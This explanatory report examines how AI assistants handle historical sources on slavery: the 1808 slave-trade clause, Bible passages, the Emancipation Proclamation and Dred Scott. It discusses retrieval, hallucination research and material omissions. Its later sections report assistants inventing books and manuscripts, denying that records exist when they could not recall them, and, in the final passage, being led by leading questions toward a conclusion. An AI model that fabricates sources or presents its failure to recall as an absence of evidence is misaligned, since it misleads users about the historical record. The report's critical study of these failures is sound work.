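# Do AI assistants answer correctly about historical sources, and do they keep the context of scripture and law?

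## What does it take to answer correctly from a historical source?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. People ask them about primary sources, which are documents from the time or the people under study, such as diaries, laws, letters and scriptures. Someone might ask what the US Constitution of 1787 provided about the slave trade, or what a verse of the Bible permits. The assistant may reply with a summary, a quotation or a reference.

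Some errors in an answer about a historical source are easier to notice than others. If the assistant cites a source that doesn't exist, a reader can find out by looking for it. An error is harder to notice when the assistant quotes a real source word for word but leaves out the next verse, an exception or a date, and so gives the reader a false belief. Which error is more likely depends partly on where the assistant gets its text.

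### Memory and retrieval

An assistant answers from memory when it has no document in front of it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, and whatever the model retains of the Constitution is in those numbers, with no stored copy to consult. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) lists two drawbacks of this approach, expensive updates and the difficulty of tracing a statement back to a source. With retrieval, a program first searches a collection (the web, a law database, an archive) and passes what it finds to the model along with the question. It usually passes on chunks, which are short pieces cut from longer documents.

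*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, expresses retrieval as a formula:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(document | question) × P(answer | question, document)

The sum runs over the documents in the collection. P(document | question) is the chance that the search returns a particular document, and P(answer | question, document) is the chance that the model gives this answer after reading it. An error can therefore come from the search or from the reading. If the search finds the right passage 60% of the time, and the model reads that passage correctly 90% of the time, only 54% of answers rest on a correct reading of the right passage.

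When AI models answer from memory, they tend to fail by making plausible guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Often the model has stored the fact but cannot recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had encoded over 95% of them and were limited mainly by recall. A legal clause with all its conditions is probably harder to recall in full than these single facts.

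The risk of a wrong answer is highest with obscure sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models about invented artworks and research papers and about real but little-known ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. They tended to guess about the little-known items, perhaps because they had seen a little about them in training. A provincial statute or a minor figure's letters may well fall into that group. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that a reference can also be invented when the claim is true. A reader who knows that the claim is right therefore still has to check the citation.

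Retrieval reduces invented sources more than it reduces the misreading of real ones. On research questions, Fan and colleagues found a faulty reference in 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims from memory and in 7.0% with web search. The share of claims whose content the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, that share fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. These percentages may not hold for history, because the study tested models from late 2025 on scientific papers, and the models could not open PDF files from the links they found. The overall pattern probably does hold.

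A search can fail to give the model most of the law it needs to answer a case. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, tested retrieval on 81 German public-law exam cases and measured what share of the provisions cited in the reference solutions it found. The best set-up found 9.6% with ten passages and 23.9% with fifty. The solutions cite 52 provisions on average, so ten passages could hardly have covered more than a fifth of them, but even fifty passages left out most of the provisions.

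Models also don't always copy the text they have word for word. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), a paper on drafting education plans from interview transcripts, checks whether quotes attributed to parents appear verbatim in the transcript. They did for 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotes and 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. The sample was only ten transcripts and the instructions did not require exact quotation, so this is weak evidence about what the models can do when told to copy. *IRB* (2026) describes a different problem. Retrieved passages seem to lead models to answer questions with false premises, even when the models can identify those premises as false from memory.

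Results for models answering from memory do not transfer to models answering from a document they are given, or vice versa. In early 2025 the historian Benjamin Breen described good work by AI models on old manuscripts, and some critics thought the models were answering from memory. Willison (2025), in *The leading AI models are now very good historians*, pointed out that Breen had given them the documents.

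### Four checks on an answer

Whichever way the assistant works, a reader can put the same four checks to its answer.

| Check | What has to hold | Error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The source and the passage exist | Fabricated citation |
| Wording | The words in quotation marks match the source | Misquotation |
| Attribution | The answer credits the right work and the right speaker | Misattribution |
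| Meaning | In context, the passage means what the answer takes it to mean | Quotation out of context, if the quoted words are accurate; unsupported citation, if the answer refers to a real source that does not back the claim |

*CiteAnchor* (2026) separates incorrect citations that still point to an identifiable work from fabricated ones, for which nobody can identify a unique source. A reader can correct a wrong year or a misspelt author and go on to the other checks, but a fabricated citation leaves no source to check.

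### The checks at work on the 1808 clause

In the National Archives' transcription, *The Constitution of the United States*, the first clause of Article I, section 9 bars Congress until 1808 from prohibiting "the Migration or Importation of such Persons" as the existing states see fit to admit. The clause allows a tax of up to ten dollars a person. It does not use the word "slave", but Lloyd and Martinez explain in *The Slave Trade Clause* that people at the time understood "persons" to mean mainly enslaved Africans.

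Existence is simple here. An answer that cited Article I, section 11 would fail at once, because Article I has ten sections.

Wording is less simple, and people were misquoting this clause long before computers existed. A House committee report of 1790, reproduced in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 1*, quotes the clause with "until the year" instead of "prior to the Year". In 1820 Charles Pinckney, who had been a delegate to the Convention that wrote the Constitution, quoted it to the House with "may think proper" instead of "shall think proper" and left out the final "for each Person". Lloyd's essay at the end of the page by Lloyd and Martinez presents a version with "the legislature" instead of "the Congress" as the Constitution's text, but that wording comes from a draft. All three versions keep the year 1808, so none misleads anyone about how long the protection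 lasted.

Checking wording also requires an agreed text. CSAC's *Debates in the Philadelphia Convention Over the Foreign Slave Trade* (2025), a set of documents from a University of Wisconsin research center, reports James Madison's objection that so long a term would be "dishonorable to the National character". The National Park Service's *August 25, 1787* gives the phrase as "dishonorable to the American character". An assistant could use either wording and have a respectable source for it.

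An answer can attribute a proposal to the wrong speaker. General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina proposed the 1808 date and Madison opposed it, so an answer that credited the date to Madison as a leading framer of the Constitution would be wrong. A different Charles Pinckney, who also represented South Carolina at the Convention, misquoted the clause in 1820.

An answer might state, with the correct reference, that under the US Constitution the importation of slaves "shall not be prohibited by the Congress". The work, the clause and the quoted words are all correct. But someone who had asked whether the Constitution protected the slave trade permanently would wrongly conclude that it did, because the quotation omits the clause's time limit of 1808. The answer fails on meaning because it quotes the clause out of context.

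The missing date was also what the delegates had bargained over, so an assistant that drops it gives its reader something close to the draft that the Convention rejected. That draft, dated 6 August in the CSAC documents, provided that importation should not "be prohibited" and set no date. Lloyd reads it as permanently denying Congress power over the trade. On 24 August a committee proposed to let Congress act from 1800, and the next day the Convention changed the year to 1808 by a vote of seven states to four.

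People make the opposite mistake too. Educating with Evidence, a teaching site at Southern Illinois University, presents the clause as part of a compromise "in return for the elimination of slave trade in 1808". The clause only barred Congress from banning the trade before 1808, and did not require a ban after that. DocsTeach's *Act Prohibiting the Importation of Slaves*, a National Archives teaching page, describes the clause as a possible time limit that did not end the trade. The ban came from a separate law, which President Jefferson signed in March 1807 and which took effect on 1 January 1808. That law did not end slavery or the sale of slaves within the country. An answer that cites the clause as the ban makes an unsupported citation.

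### Three kinds of context

Each of those two mistakes takes different material to correct. The *surrounding text* is the rest of the sentence and the sentences or verses next to the quoted words. It is enough to restore the date, which appears later in the same sentence.

*Document context* is what other parts of the same work contribute, such as definitions, exceptions and amendments. For example, Article V of the Constitution forbade any amendment before 1808 that affected the clause in section 9. Someone who read only section 9 would miss this and might suppose that a large enough majority could have ended the protection early by amending the Constitution in 1795.

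*Outside context* comes from beyond the work and covers who wrote it, when and for whom, and how a tradition or a court has read it. Examples are the 1807 law and the fact that "such Persons" meant mainly enslaved Africans. Another is the later use of the clause. Justia's *Importation of Slaves* recounts how Chief Justice Taney, in the Dred Scott case, combined it with the provision on escaped slaves to argue that enslaved people and their descendants were not "citizens". Madison's objection has an outside context too. It is recorded in his own notes, and the Quill Project's *25 August* summarizes the historian Mary Sarah Bilder's argument that he probably wrote this part of them in 1789 and may have added or changed his antislavery remarks then.

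### When an omission matters

No answer could include all of this. Every quotation leaves something out, which helps a reader with a narrow question. The omissions that matter are *material omissions*, which leave out context that would change a careful reader's answer to the question asked.

The same omission can therefore be harmless in one answer and serious in another. If someone asks whether Congress could have banned slave imports in 1795, the answer is no, even if it leaves out the date when the protection ended. If they ask whether the protection was permanent, the answer depends on that date. The ten-dollar tax is irrelevant to both questions, but it fully answers whether the federal government could tax the trade.

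*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) offers a stricter-looking rule for one type of cited answer, which may drop extraneous information as long as each sentence conveys no more than its source does. The rule excludes "Congress may not prohibit importation," because leaving out the date makes the claim larger than the original. But some answers satisfy the rule and still mislead. "Congress could not ban slave imports before 1808" follows from the clause, yet it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether imports were legal everywhere until then. The clause restrained only Congress, and as George Mason told the Convention, Maryland and Virginia had already banned imports.

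Worledge and colleagues also observe that when an answer quotes its source exactly, the user only needs to check that the quotation is not out of context. With a constitution or a scripture, checking the context can take most of the effort of verifying an answer.

Sometimes the full context does not settle the matter. In another document from the University of Chicago Press collection, George Nicholas complained that opponents, who were arguing about the complete text, attacked this clause both for promoting slavery and for destroying it. Lawyers later disagreed over whether "migration" included the slave trade inside the United States. According to *The Constitution and the Migration of Slaves*, Madison supported the Southern reading, under which Congress had no power over that trade even after 1808. An answer about that power omits something material if it leaves out the disagreement.

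### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers who count errors of this kind mostly report the same few measures. Suppose 10 answers out of 100 contain a material omission, and a checking program flags 8 answers, 6 of them correctly. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are actual errors, here 6 of 8, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of actual errors that the program flagged, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a program cannot score well by flagging everything. Flagging all 100 answers would give a recall of 100%, a precision of 10% and an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

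F1 can also measure wording. Zubaer and colleagues gave models the name of a German legal provision and asked for its text from memory. They scored the result with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Precision is the share of the model's words that belong to this series, and recall is the share of the official text's words that do.

A high F1 score does not guarantee that an answer preserves the source's meaning. The 1808 clause has 54 words. If a model leaves out the ten words that set the date limit and gets the other 44 right, its F1 is 0.90. Charles Pinckney's 1820 version, which changes and drops several words but keeps the date, would score 0.86.

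## When does omitted context change what a text on slavery says?

People have quoted texts in arguments about slavery for centuries, and writers on every side have cut a verse or a clause short. A reader can check whether the missing words matter by answering the same simple question twice, first from the short extract and then from the fuller text.

### Four passages of scripture

Exodus, the second book of the Bible, has a law on masters who beat their slaves, which Worthy.Bible's *Exodus Chapter 21* gives in the King James translation of 1611. Verse 20 says that a man must be punished if he strikes his servant with a rod and the servant dies "under his hand". Someone who reads only this verse will conclude that biblical law punished a master for beating a slave to death. Verse 21 limits this to slaves who died quickly. If the slave "continue a day or two", the master "shall not be punished",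 because the slave "is his money". Under verses 18 and 19, a man who injures another in a fight must pay for the victim's lost time and his cure, but verse 21 requires no such payment from a slave's owner.

Verse 21 excuses more in some translations than in others. TIPs' *Translation commentary on Exod 21:21*, a guide for Bible translators, gives the literal Hebrew as "if he will stand a day or days". Most translators take "stand" to mean "stay alive", so the master goes unpunished even if the slave dies on the third day. In the New International Version, the slave gets up after a day or two, which sounds more like a recovery.

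Leviticus 25:44–46 allowed Israelites to buy slaves from the surrounding nations, keep them for life and leave them to their children. Bowen (2023), in *Evangelicals and the Old Testament, Did the Old Testament Endorse Slavery?*, translates the end of verse 44 as "from them you may purchase male and female slaves". The preceding verses, 39–43, concern an Israelite who becomes poor and sells himself to another Israelite. Bowen explains that the buyer must treat him as a hired worker and release him in the Jubilee, which came every fiftieth year. Quoting only verses 39–43 would suggest that Leviticus did not allow Israelites to own slaves.

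Ephesians, a New Testament letter that bears Paul's name, tells slaves to obey. Find.Bible, a website about Bible editions, quotes the start of 6:5 as "Servants, be obedient to them that are your masters according to the flesh". Read alone, 6:5 seems to put duties only on slaves. In 6:9, however, the writer tells masters to behave in the same spirit and to stop threatening, because they too have a master in heaven, who does not favour one person over another. The passage does not tell masters to free their slaves, whether or not 6:9 is included.

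Deuteronomy 23:15–16 (verses 16–17 in Hebrew Bibles) is harder to interpret. The law forbids handing over "a slave who seeks refuge from his master" (the translation used in Eurasia Review's *The Torah’s Asylum Commandment Not To Return A Runaway Slave*) and lets the runaway live wherever he chooses. The neighbouring verses do not settle whether it protected every runaway slave in Israel or only those who came from abroad.

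The blog Exegesis and Theology (2021) collects the arguments for the narrower reading:

- The runaway is to live "in your midst", which suggests that he comes from outside.
- Ancient states made treaties to return each other's runaways, so a law that refuses to do so makes sense as a law about foreigners.
- Deuteronomy's rules for releasing debt slaves avoid the Hebrew word *eved* (slave) until the debt slave agrees to stay for good. The runaway is an *eved*, so he is probably not an Israelite debtor.
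- The preceding verses deal with war. The 12th-century commentator Abraham Ibn Ezra pictured a foreign slave running to the Israelite army's camp.

Old Jewish sources lean the same way. OpenBible's *Deuteronomy 23:15* reports that Onkelos, an ancient Aramaic translation, has "a slave of the Gentiles".

Another blog, Deconstructing Christian Deconstruction (2024), gives the case for the wider reading, which it credits to the biblical scholar Wright. The law does not say that it applies only to foreigners, and the free choice of a home could simply be a benefit for a weak person. On this reading, the law pressed masters to treat slaves well enough that none would want to leave. The difference matters because if any slave could end his slavery by walking to the next town, the lifelong ownership in Leviticus 25 would have been very hard to enforce. The narrower reading has more specific evidence,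 but most of it is indirect, and the law's wording is general.

### The "Slave Bible" of 1807

In 1807 a London firm printed a Bible, now called the Slave Bible, with most of the text missing. Its title began *Select Parts of the Holy Bible* and named enslaved people in the British West Indies as its readers. It came from a missionary society founded in 1794 by Beilby Porteus, a bishop of London who opposed the slave trade. Hurlbert (2023) estimates in *The Slave Bible* that it contained roughly 10% of the Old Testament and almost half of the New.

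In the usual account, the editors cut whatever might encourage a revolt. The Museum of the Bible in Washington, which exhibited a copy of the "Slave Bible" in 2018 and 2019, told visitors that the publishers "deliberately removed portions of the biblical text" that could inspire hope of liberation. Smithsonian magazine's *Heavily Abridged ‘Slave Bible’ Removed Passages That Might Encourage Uprisings* gave the same explanation, and McKillop-Mash, in *The ‘Slave Bible’ of 1807*, a post for Oxford's Bodleian Library, called the book "shockingly bowdlerised". Some of the omissions fit this account well. The book leaves out the first eighteen chapters of Exodus, in which the Israelites escape from Egypt, and Galatians 3:28, which contains the words "there is neither bond nor free".

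Hurlbert, a lecturer in Hebrew Bible at Durham University, found that the rest of the contents fit it badly. The editors kept Exodus 20:2, in which God recalls bringing Israel "out of the house of bondage", and more than a dozen other references to the escape. They also kept Isaiah 58:6, with its call to "let the oppressed go free", and Luke 4:18, on preaching "deliverance to the captives". Abolitionist preachers used both verses.

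The editors also left out texts that defenders of slavery relied on, above all Leviticus 25:44–46 and Paul's letter to Philemon, which seems to accept that a slave remains a slave until his owner frees him. *The “Slave Bible” is Not What You Think* (Hicks-Keeton, 2020) also lists Exodus 21:2–11 and Colossians 3:22–4:1 among the missing proslavery texts.

Popular descriptions of the book also leave out context. Find.Bible mentions that the editors kept Ephesians 6:5, which tells slaves to obey their masters, but they kept all of chapters 4 to 6, including the duties of masters in 6:9. A Smithsonian writer pointed out that the book omits Jeremiah 22:13, which condemns a man who uses his neighbour's labour without paying wages. As Hurlbert notes, all of Jeremiah is absent, so the omission is poor evidence that anyone singled out that verse.

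The museum also shortened a quotation about selecting Bible passages. An exhibition panel quoted Porteus as calling for prayers and passages from the Bible, especially those on "the duties of slaves towards their masters". Hicks-Keeton restored the missing words, which show that Porteus wanted passages mainly from the Psalms, the Proverbs, the Gospels and "the plainest and most practical parts of the Epistles", and that his remark about the duties of slaves applied only to the Epistles. In this letter to colonial governors and planters, he was suggesting what local clergy might prepare, not ordering anyone to edit a Bible. The letter dates from 1808, a year after the book was first printed, and the book contains no Psalms, which supports her reading.

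Even so, the editors' motives may not have been innocent. Missionaries could work on a plantation only with the owner's permission, and Porteus assured owners that Christianity made slaves more obedient. An editor who wanted to convert slaves without alarming their masters would have had good reason to leave out the plagues that forced Pharaoh to let the Israelites go. Hurlbert's evidence refutes the claim that the book removed every reference to liberation, and makes conversion the likelier main purpose, but caution about revolt may also have been a motive. Kocheri (2024) stated in *England's Book of Shame* that no credible research had yet analysed the motives behind the book.

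### Four texts from American law and politics

In the Emancipation Proclamation of 1 January 1863 (*Transcript of the Proclamation*), Lincoln declares that people held as slaves in the places he has designated "are, and henceforward shall be free". He exempts thirteen Louisiana parishes (including New Orleans), the forty-eight counties that were becoming West Virginia, and seven other Virginia counties, leaving them "precisely as if this proclamation were not issued". Someone who reads only the declaration of freedom, without the exemptions, will wrongly conclude that the Proclamation freed people enslaved in New Orleans.

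Even the complete text of the Emancipation Proclamation leaves out context that a modern reader needs. Lincoln named ten states, and a reader has to know already that the list omits Tennessee, even though it had joined the Confederacy, and the slave states that had stayed in the Union.

Those gaps are part of the reason for the Thirteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in December 1865. A shortened quotation might read "Neither slavery nor involuntary servitude ... shall exist within the United States", omitting "except as a punishment for crime whereof the party shall have been duly convicted". If the question is whether the amendment banned all forced labour, the exception changes the answer from yes to no. The opening line of the National Archives' *13th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution* also omits the exception, but its statement that the amendment "abolished slavery in the United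 States" is enough to answer which amendment ended slavery as an institution.

An inscription at the Jefferson Memorial in Washington joins passages from several of Thomas Jefferson's writings. One passage declares it "written in the book of fate" that "these people", meaning enslaved Americans, "are to be free". The next passage calls for a law to educate the common people. A visitor could easily conclude that Jefferson expected freed slaves to become educated fellow citizens.

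Monticello's *Quotations on the Jefferson Memorial*, from the museum at Jefferson's house, prints the originals. The words on education come from a letter of 1786, and those on freedom come from a passage in his autobiography that the *Extract from Thomas Jefferson’s Draft Autobiography* dates to 8 February 1821. In the next sentence of that passage, Jefferson calls it equally certain that "the two races, equally free, cannot live in the same government". He went on to write of emancipation together with deportation. Jefferson thought that slavery would end, and the inscription conveys this even without the missing sentence. But it also suggests he thought that Black and white Americans would then share a country, which the autobiography shows he did not believe. The National Park Service, which runs the memorial, publishes the fuller passages in *Northeast Portico*.

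Dred Scott, an enslaved man from Missouri, sued for his freedom because his owner had taken him to live where slavery was illegal. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1857. Chief Justice Roger Taney's opinion for the court contains his most famous words, that Black people "had no rights which the white man was bound to respect". Quoted alone, these words read as Taney's own view of Black people in 1857.

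In the full text of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, Taney attributes the view to white people, describing how they had regarded Africans for more than a century before the Declaration of Independence. He called that opinion "at that time fixed and universal". People began arguing at once over what he meant. The American Scholar's *Bound to Respect* recounts a Senate debate of January 1862 in which Jacob Collamer of Vermont treated the words as the doctrine of the decision. James Pearce of Maryland replied that Taney had only reported past opinions, and that the courts of every slave state enforced many rights of Black people.

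Pearce was right about the sentence, but the context doesn't change the answer to whether the court accepted Black Americans as citizens. Taney based his decision on the old opinion, writing that the Constitution "must be construed now as it was understood at the time of its adoption". He concluded that no descendant of enslaved Africans, even a free one, could be a citizen of the United States or sue as one in a federal court. An answer that stops at "he was only describing the past" is therefore as misleading as the quotation without its context.

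Taney left open whether a Black person might take part in other kinds of federal case, so "no rights at all" overstates the ruling. Some other context about him matters to a biographer but not to someone asking what the court decided. For example, in 1819, as a lawyer, he called slavery "a blot on our national character", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Real Justice Taney*.

### Who decides which context is right?

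Taney also shows that context can narrow a text's meaning as well as correct a misreading. He conceded that the words "all men are created equal" in the Declaration "would seem to embrace the whole human family". He then cited colonial laws. A Maryland law of 1717 made a free Black person who married a white person a slave for life, and a Massachusetts law of 1705 had Black people whipped for striking a Christian. He argued that men who lived under such laws could not have meant to include Black people.

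The laws Taney cited were real, but he had selected which ones to cite. Justice Benjamin Curtis chose different evidence in his dissent, pointing out that free Black men could vote in five of the states when the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, took effect. Both judges supplied historical context, so asking for "more context" would not have settled their disagreement.

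Readers of the Bible have divided in much the same way. Slaveholders and their allies relied on the particular laws. Hurlbert reports that in Britain and the United States they often cited Leviticus 25:44–46 and Philemon. To apply an ancient Israelite law to the colonies, they had to decide who now counted as the foreigner. The English minister Matthew Henry did this in passing in his early 18th-century *Commentary*, where he wrote that the slave in Exodus 21:20 must be a Gentile, "as the negroes to our planters". Readers who did the same had a reason to pass quickly over Exodus 21:16, a few lines earlier, which sets the death penalty for anyone who "stealeth a man, and selleth him".

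Abolitionists used that verse, and they read the slave laws in light of broader principles from elsewhere in the Bible. One was Peter's statement in Acts 10 that God is "no respecter of persons", which the American Scholar traces through speeches by Henry Highland Garnet, Frederick Douglass and John Brown. Ephesians 6:9 gives masters the same reason for restraint, so a quotation that ends at 6:5 leaves out an idea that abolitionists relied on.

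They also cited individual laws when these helped. Diamond (2023), in *Do Not Turn Away*, describes an 1861 tract by Samuel Joseph May against the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required officials in free states to return runaways to their owners. May put Deuteronomy 23:15–16 on the title page. The biblical law supports his case if it covers all runaways, but if it covers only slaves from abroad, an opponent could have answered that a man who fled from Virginia to Boston had never left the United States. May could have replied that the principle of refuge still applied, but he would then be arguing from the law's purpose instead of its wording.

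Interpreters disagree about that purpose too. Mosaic (2023) contrasts Ibn Ezra, who thought sheltering the runaway was a matter of God's honour, with the philosopher Moses Maimonides, who thought the law taught people to side with the weak and abused. Maimonides' account gives much more support to an argument for abolition.

Modern religious defenders tend to compare biblical law with the practice of other ancient societies. A commentary on Bible Portal treats Exodus 21:20–21 as a protection for slaves, because Roman masters could have slaves beaten to death for trivial faults. The Methodist scholar Adam Clarke defended verse 21 as a rule of evidence, arguing that a slave who lived for a day or two might have died of something else, so the law gave the accused the benefit of the doubt.

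The comparison is strongest for Deuteronomy 23. *The Commandment Not to Return a Runaway Slave to His Master* quotes the scholar Jeffrey Tigay, who finds only one remotely similar practice in the ancient world, the asylum that certain temples gave to slaves who fled harsh masters. That asylum was usually temporary. Comparisons like these help to show whether Israel's laws were milder than its neighbours' laws, but a defender who offers them when the question is whether Israel's laws allowed slavery has changed the subject.

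Bowen, a critic of such defences, agrees with Clarke that a delay before death gave the master the benefit of the doubt. But he stresses that the law expected masters to beat slaves, and he wants readers to judge the law by what it permitted.

Bowen's dispute with the Christian writer Paul Copan shows how the meaning of a law can depend on which texts are read as one document. Under Exodus 21:2–6, a Hebrew debt slave goes free after six years, but if his master gave him a wife, she and the children stay with the master. Copan suggests that the man could wait for them to finish their own term of service. Bowen answers that the passage gives the wife no term, and that she was almost certainly a slave for life. But Deuteronomy 15 extends the six-year release to Hebrew women, and a believer who reads the five books of Moses as a single law can apply that rule to Exodus. Bowen thinks the rule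 may be a later change, or may concern a different kind of female slave, and that in either case it would not show what the law in Exodus meant.

Bowen also disagrees with other evangelicals about the word *ahuzzah*, or property, which Leviticus 25:45–46 uses for foreign slaves. Some defenders take it to mean only the slave's labour, citing verses 47–55, where the price for buying back a slave depends on the years left until the Jubilee. Bowen replies that those verses concern an Israelite and do not contain the word, which elsewhere usually means land that someone owns. Bowen's argument is stronger because the chapter contrasts Israelites with foreigners.

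The opposing sides still agree on a good deal. Bowen and the commentary on Bible Portal draw opposite lessons from Exodus 21:21, but both would need the verse to answer a question about masters who killed slaves. This suggests treating an omission as material for everyone if the missing words are in the text and change the answer whichever side is reading. If the answer changes only after the reader accepts a disputed translation, a theory of how the books fit together or a choice of historical comparison, whether the omission is material depends on interpretation.

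| Text | What every side needs in order to answer the plain question | What depends on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Exodus 21:20 | Verse 21 spares the master if the slave lives a day or two | Whether the slave has to recover, and whether the law chiefly protected slaves or masters |
| Leviticus 25:39–43 | Verses 44–46 allow Israelites to buy foreigners and keep them for life | Whether "property" means the person or only the labour |
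| Ephesians 6:5 | Verse 9 puts duties on masters | Whether those duties undermine slavery itself |
| Deuteronomy 23:15–16 | Nothing in the neighbouring verses settles the answer | Whether the law covers all runaways or only foreign ones |
| Emancipation Proclamation | The list of exempted places | Very little |
| Thirteenth Amendment | The exception for people convicted of crimes | Which kinds of prison labour the exception allows |
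| Taney's "no rights" | He was describing past opinion, and he let it decide the case | Whether that opinion was as universal as he claimed |
| Jefferson's "to be free" | The next sentence rules out a shared government | How far a memorial may fairly abridge |

No single piece of context makes an answer about the entries in the last column complete. Stating flatly that Deuteronomy protected every runaway slave, or that it protected only foreigners, omits the material fact that informed readers disagree, and why.

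Translators make some of these choices before anyone quotes the text. The King James Version has "servants" in Ephesians 6:5, where the Greek word, *doulos*, means "slave". *Obscuring New Testament Slavery* (2025), a journal article, covers the history of how translators have handled that word. Someone who reads only the King James Version could read the whole chapter, including 6:9, and still think the servants were household staff.

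## What have assistants been shown to leave out when asked about slavery?

Searches found no systematic test of AI assistants on texts about slavery, though one may exist. An exception in a statute or the next verse of a chapter would make a good test, because a careful reader can say in advance which missing words change the answer. The searches did find a small number of conversations and screenshots, mostly from 2023, which teachers, bloggers and journalists usually published because something had gone wrong. These can show that a failure happened but not how often, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones involved.

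In the published cases, assistants asked about slavery mostly left out people, records and events. No case clearly shows an assistant quoting a text on slavery and cutting it short, and none concerns the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for convicts or the Quran's verses on slavery.

### The founders

In a March 2023 opinion piece, the law professor Sheryll Cashin reported that when she asked ChatGPT about the American founders and slavery, it left out Gouverneur Morris's speeches at the Constitutional Convention. Morris, a Pennsylvania delegate, told the Convention that slavery was "a nefarious institution". An answer about whether any delegate condemned slavery should mention him, though he matters less to the question of whether the Convention considered abolishing it. According to the newsletter *Ron DeSantis’ culture war lieutenant* (2023), which promoted her article, Cashin argued that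 even the founders who spoke against slavery were debating how far to accommodate it.

ChatGPT went further in one exchange in flyingpenguin's undated blog post *ChatGPT Fails at Basic American Slavery History*. The blogger pasted in a 2015 headline about George Washington and slavery, and ChatGPT replied that there was "no historical evidence" for it, although the historian Erica Armstrong Dunbar had published a book of such evidence in 2017. The blogger then asked about "rica Armstrong Dunbar", with the first letter missing, and ChatGPT answered that it had no information about "Erica Armstrong Dunbar". The blogger took the corrected spelling as proof that the model had information about her work, but it is weak evidence, since a model can complete a common first name without having retained anything about the historian.

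The blogger's own account of Washington also contains an error. The blogger writes that Washington ordered that his slaves should not go free after his death. His will directed that the people he owned himself should go free when his wife died, and she freed them sooner. Anyone who marked ChatGPT's answers against this blog post would therefore mark a correct statement about the will as wrong. But Washington also advertised a ten-dollar reward for Ona Judge, who had escaped from his household, so an answer about his attitude to slavery that included only the will or only the advertisement would mislead.

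### Records that the assistants missed

Benton (2023) came closest to a planned test. He co-directs the Northeast Slavery Records Index, a free database of slavery records from Pennsylvania to Maine. In June 2023 he gave the same seven prompts to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini). In two prompts he asked about slavery records in a particular place, and in the other five about an enslaved person and how the assistant knew what it reported.

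| Person | ChatGPT | Bing | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cox, New York | Found nothing | Accurate short account | Invented a life story and a book |
| Richard Wheeler, New Jersey | Found nothing | Found nothing | Found nothing |
| Flora, Connecticut | Found nothing | Found nothing | Described a bill of sale, with a date about 25 years too late |
| Bilhah, Massachusetts | Found nothing, and denied that records existed | Accurate short account | Declined to answer |
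| Ben, New York | Found nothing, and got his owner's family wrong | Found nothing on Ben, but reported his owner's slave ships | Found nothing, and got his owner's family wrong |

Eleven of the fifteen answers contained nothing about the person. Both accurate accounts came from Bing, which searched the web, while ChatGPT answered from memory. But Bing found nothing on Wheeler, even though the article it used for Cox also tells Wheeler's story.

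ChatGPT said that "there are no records or historical accounts" directly linking Bilhah to Edward Holyoke, the Harvard president who enslaved her. Bing found an account of her on Harvard's websites, along with a plaque that Harvard unveiled in 2016. If ChatGPT had said only that it found nothing, the reader would have known to look elsewhere. The mistake is the same as in the Washington exchange, where the model couldn't recall something and answered as if historians had no record of it.

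Bard called Cox "an indentured servant", so a reader would not have learned that he was a slave. It cited a book, *The Escape of John Cox*, and a manuscript by Cox. Neither exists, and Cox could not read or write. When Benton let Bard try again, it said the manuscript was in the Library of Congress. *Artificial Intelligence or Fake Intelligence*, on a Dickinson College course website, records a similar failure from January 2023, when ChatGPT used fake sources in an essay on whether the college should change its name because John Dickinson had owned slaves.

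When prompted about Worcester, Massachusetts, ChatGPT made an error that would be harder to notice. It described a gradual emancipation that began with the state's 1780 constitution, in which people already enslaved remained so until their owners freed them or they escaped. Benton points out that a series of court cases between 1781 and 1783 ended slavery in Massachusetts for everyone at once. The model may have mixed in the history of Pennsylvania and Connecticut, which did pass gradual emancipation laws in those years. Anyone who wanted to know whether a particular person in Worcester was free in 1784 would have got the wrong answer.

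Benton asked the assistants to use his index when answering about Albany, New York. ChatGPT and Bing replied that they could not. Bard agreed and reported "over 1,200 records", although the index had 2,765 for the county and 916 for the city. When Benton's team asked for examples, Bard gave the whipping of a man named Quock Walker in 1781, wrongly placing it in New York. Walker lived in Massachusetts, where his lawsuits were among the cases that ended slavery. ChatGPT had left this history out of its answer on Worcester.

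Benton chose well-documented people and places. Cox, Wheeler and Flora are easy to find with a web search, although he concedes that Ben was hard to find. He scored the answers himself, but he gave every assistant the same prompts and published both the successes and the failures, so his results are better evidence than a single screenshot.

### Leviticus and leading questions

The best-documented exchange about scripture comes from The Humanist's *Using the Bible to Explore ChatGPT’s Conception of Humanist Ethics*. The article is undated but treats Congress's first "insight forum" on AI, held in September 2023, as recent. Its writers used GPT-3.5, the free model at the time, and set out to make it agree that the Christian Bible is unethical. Their argument had two premises:

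- Any document that advocates for slavery is unethical.
- The Christian Bible advocates for slavery.

ChatGPT first answered questions about the Bible's ethics by describing what different people believe. It then answered "No" to the question "Is slavery good?" and was led from there to accept the first premise of the argument. The discussion of the second premise covered Leviticus 25:44–46, which allows Israelites to buy foreigners as slaves and keep them for life.

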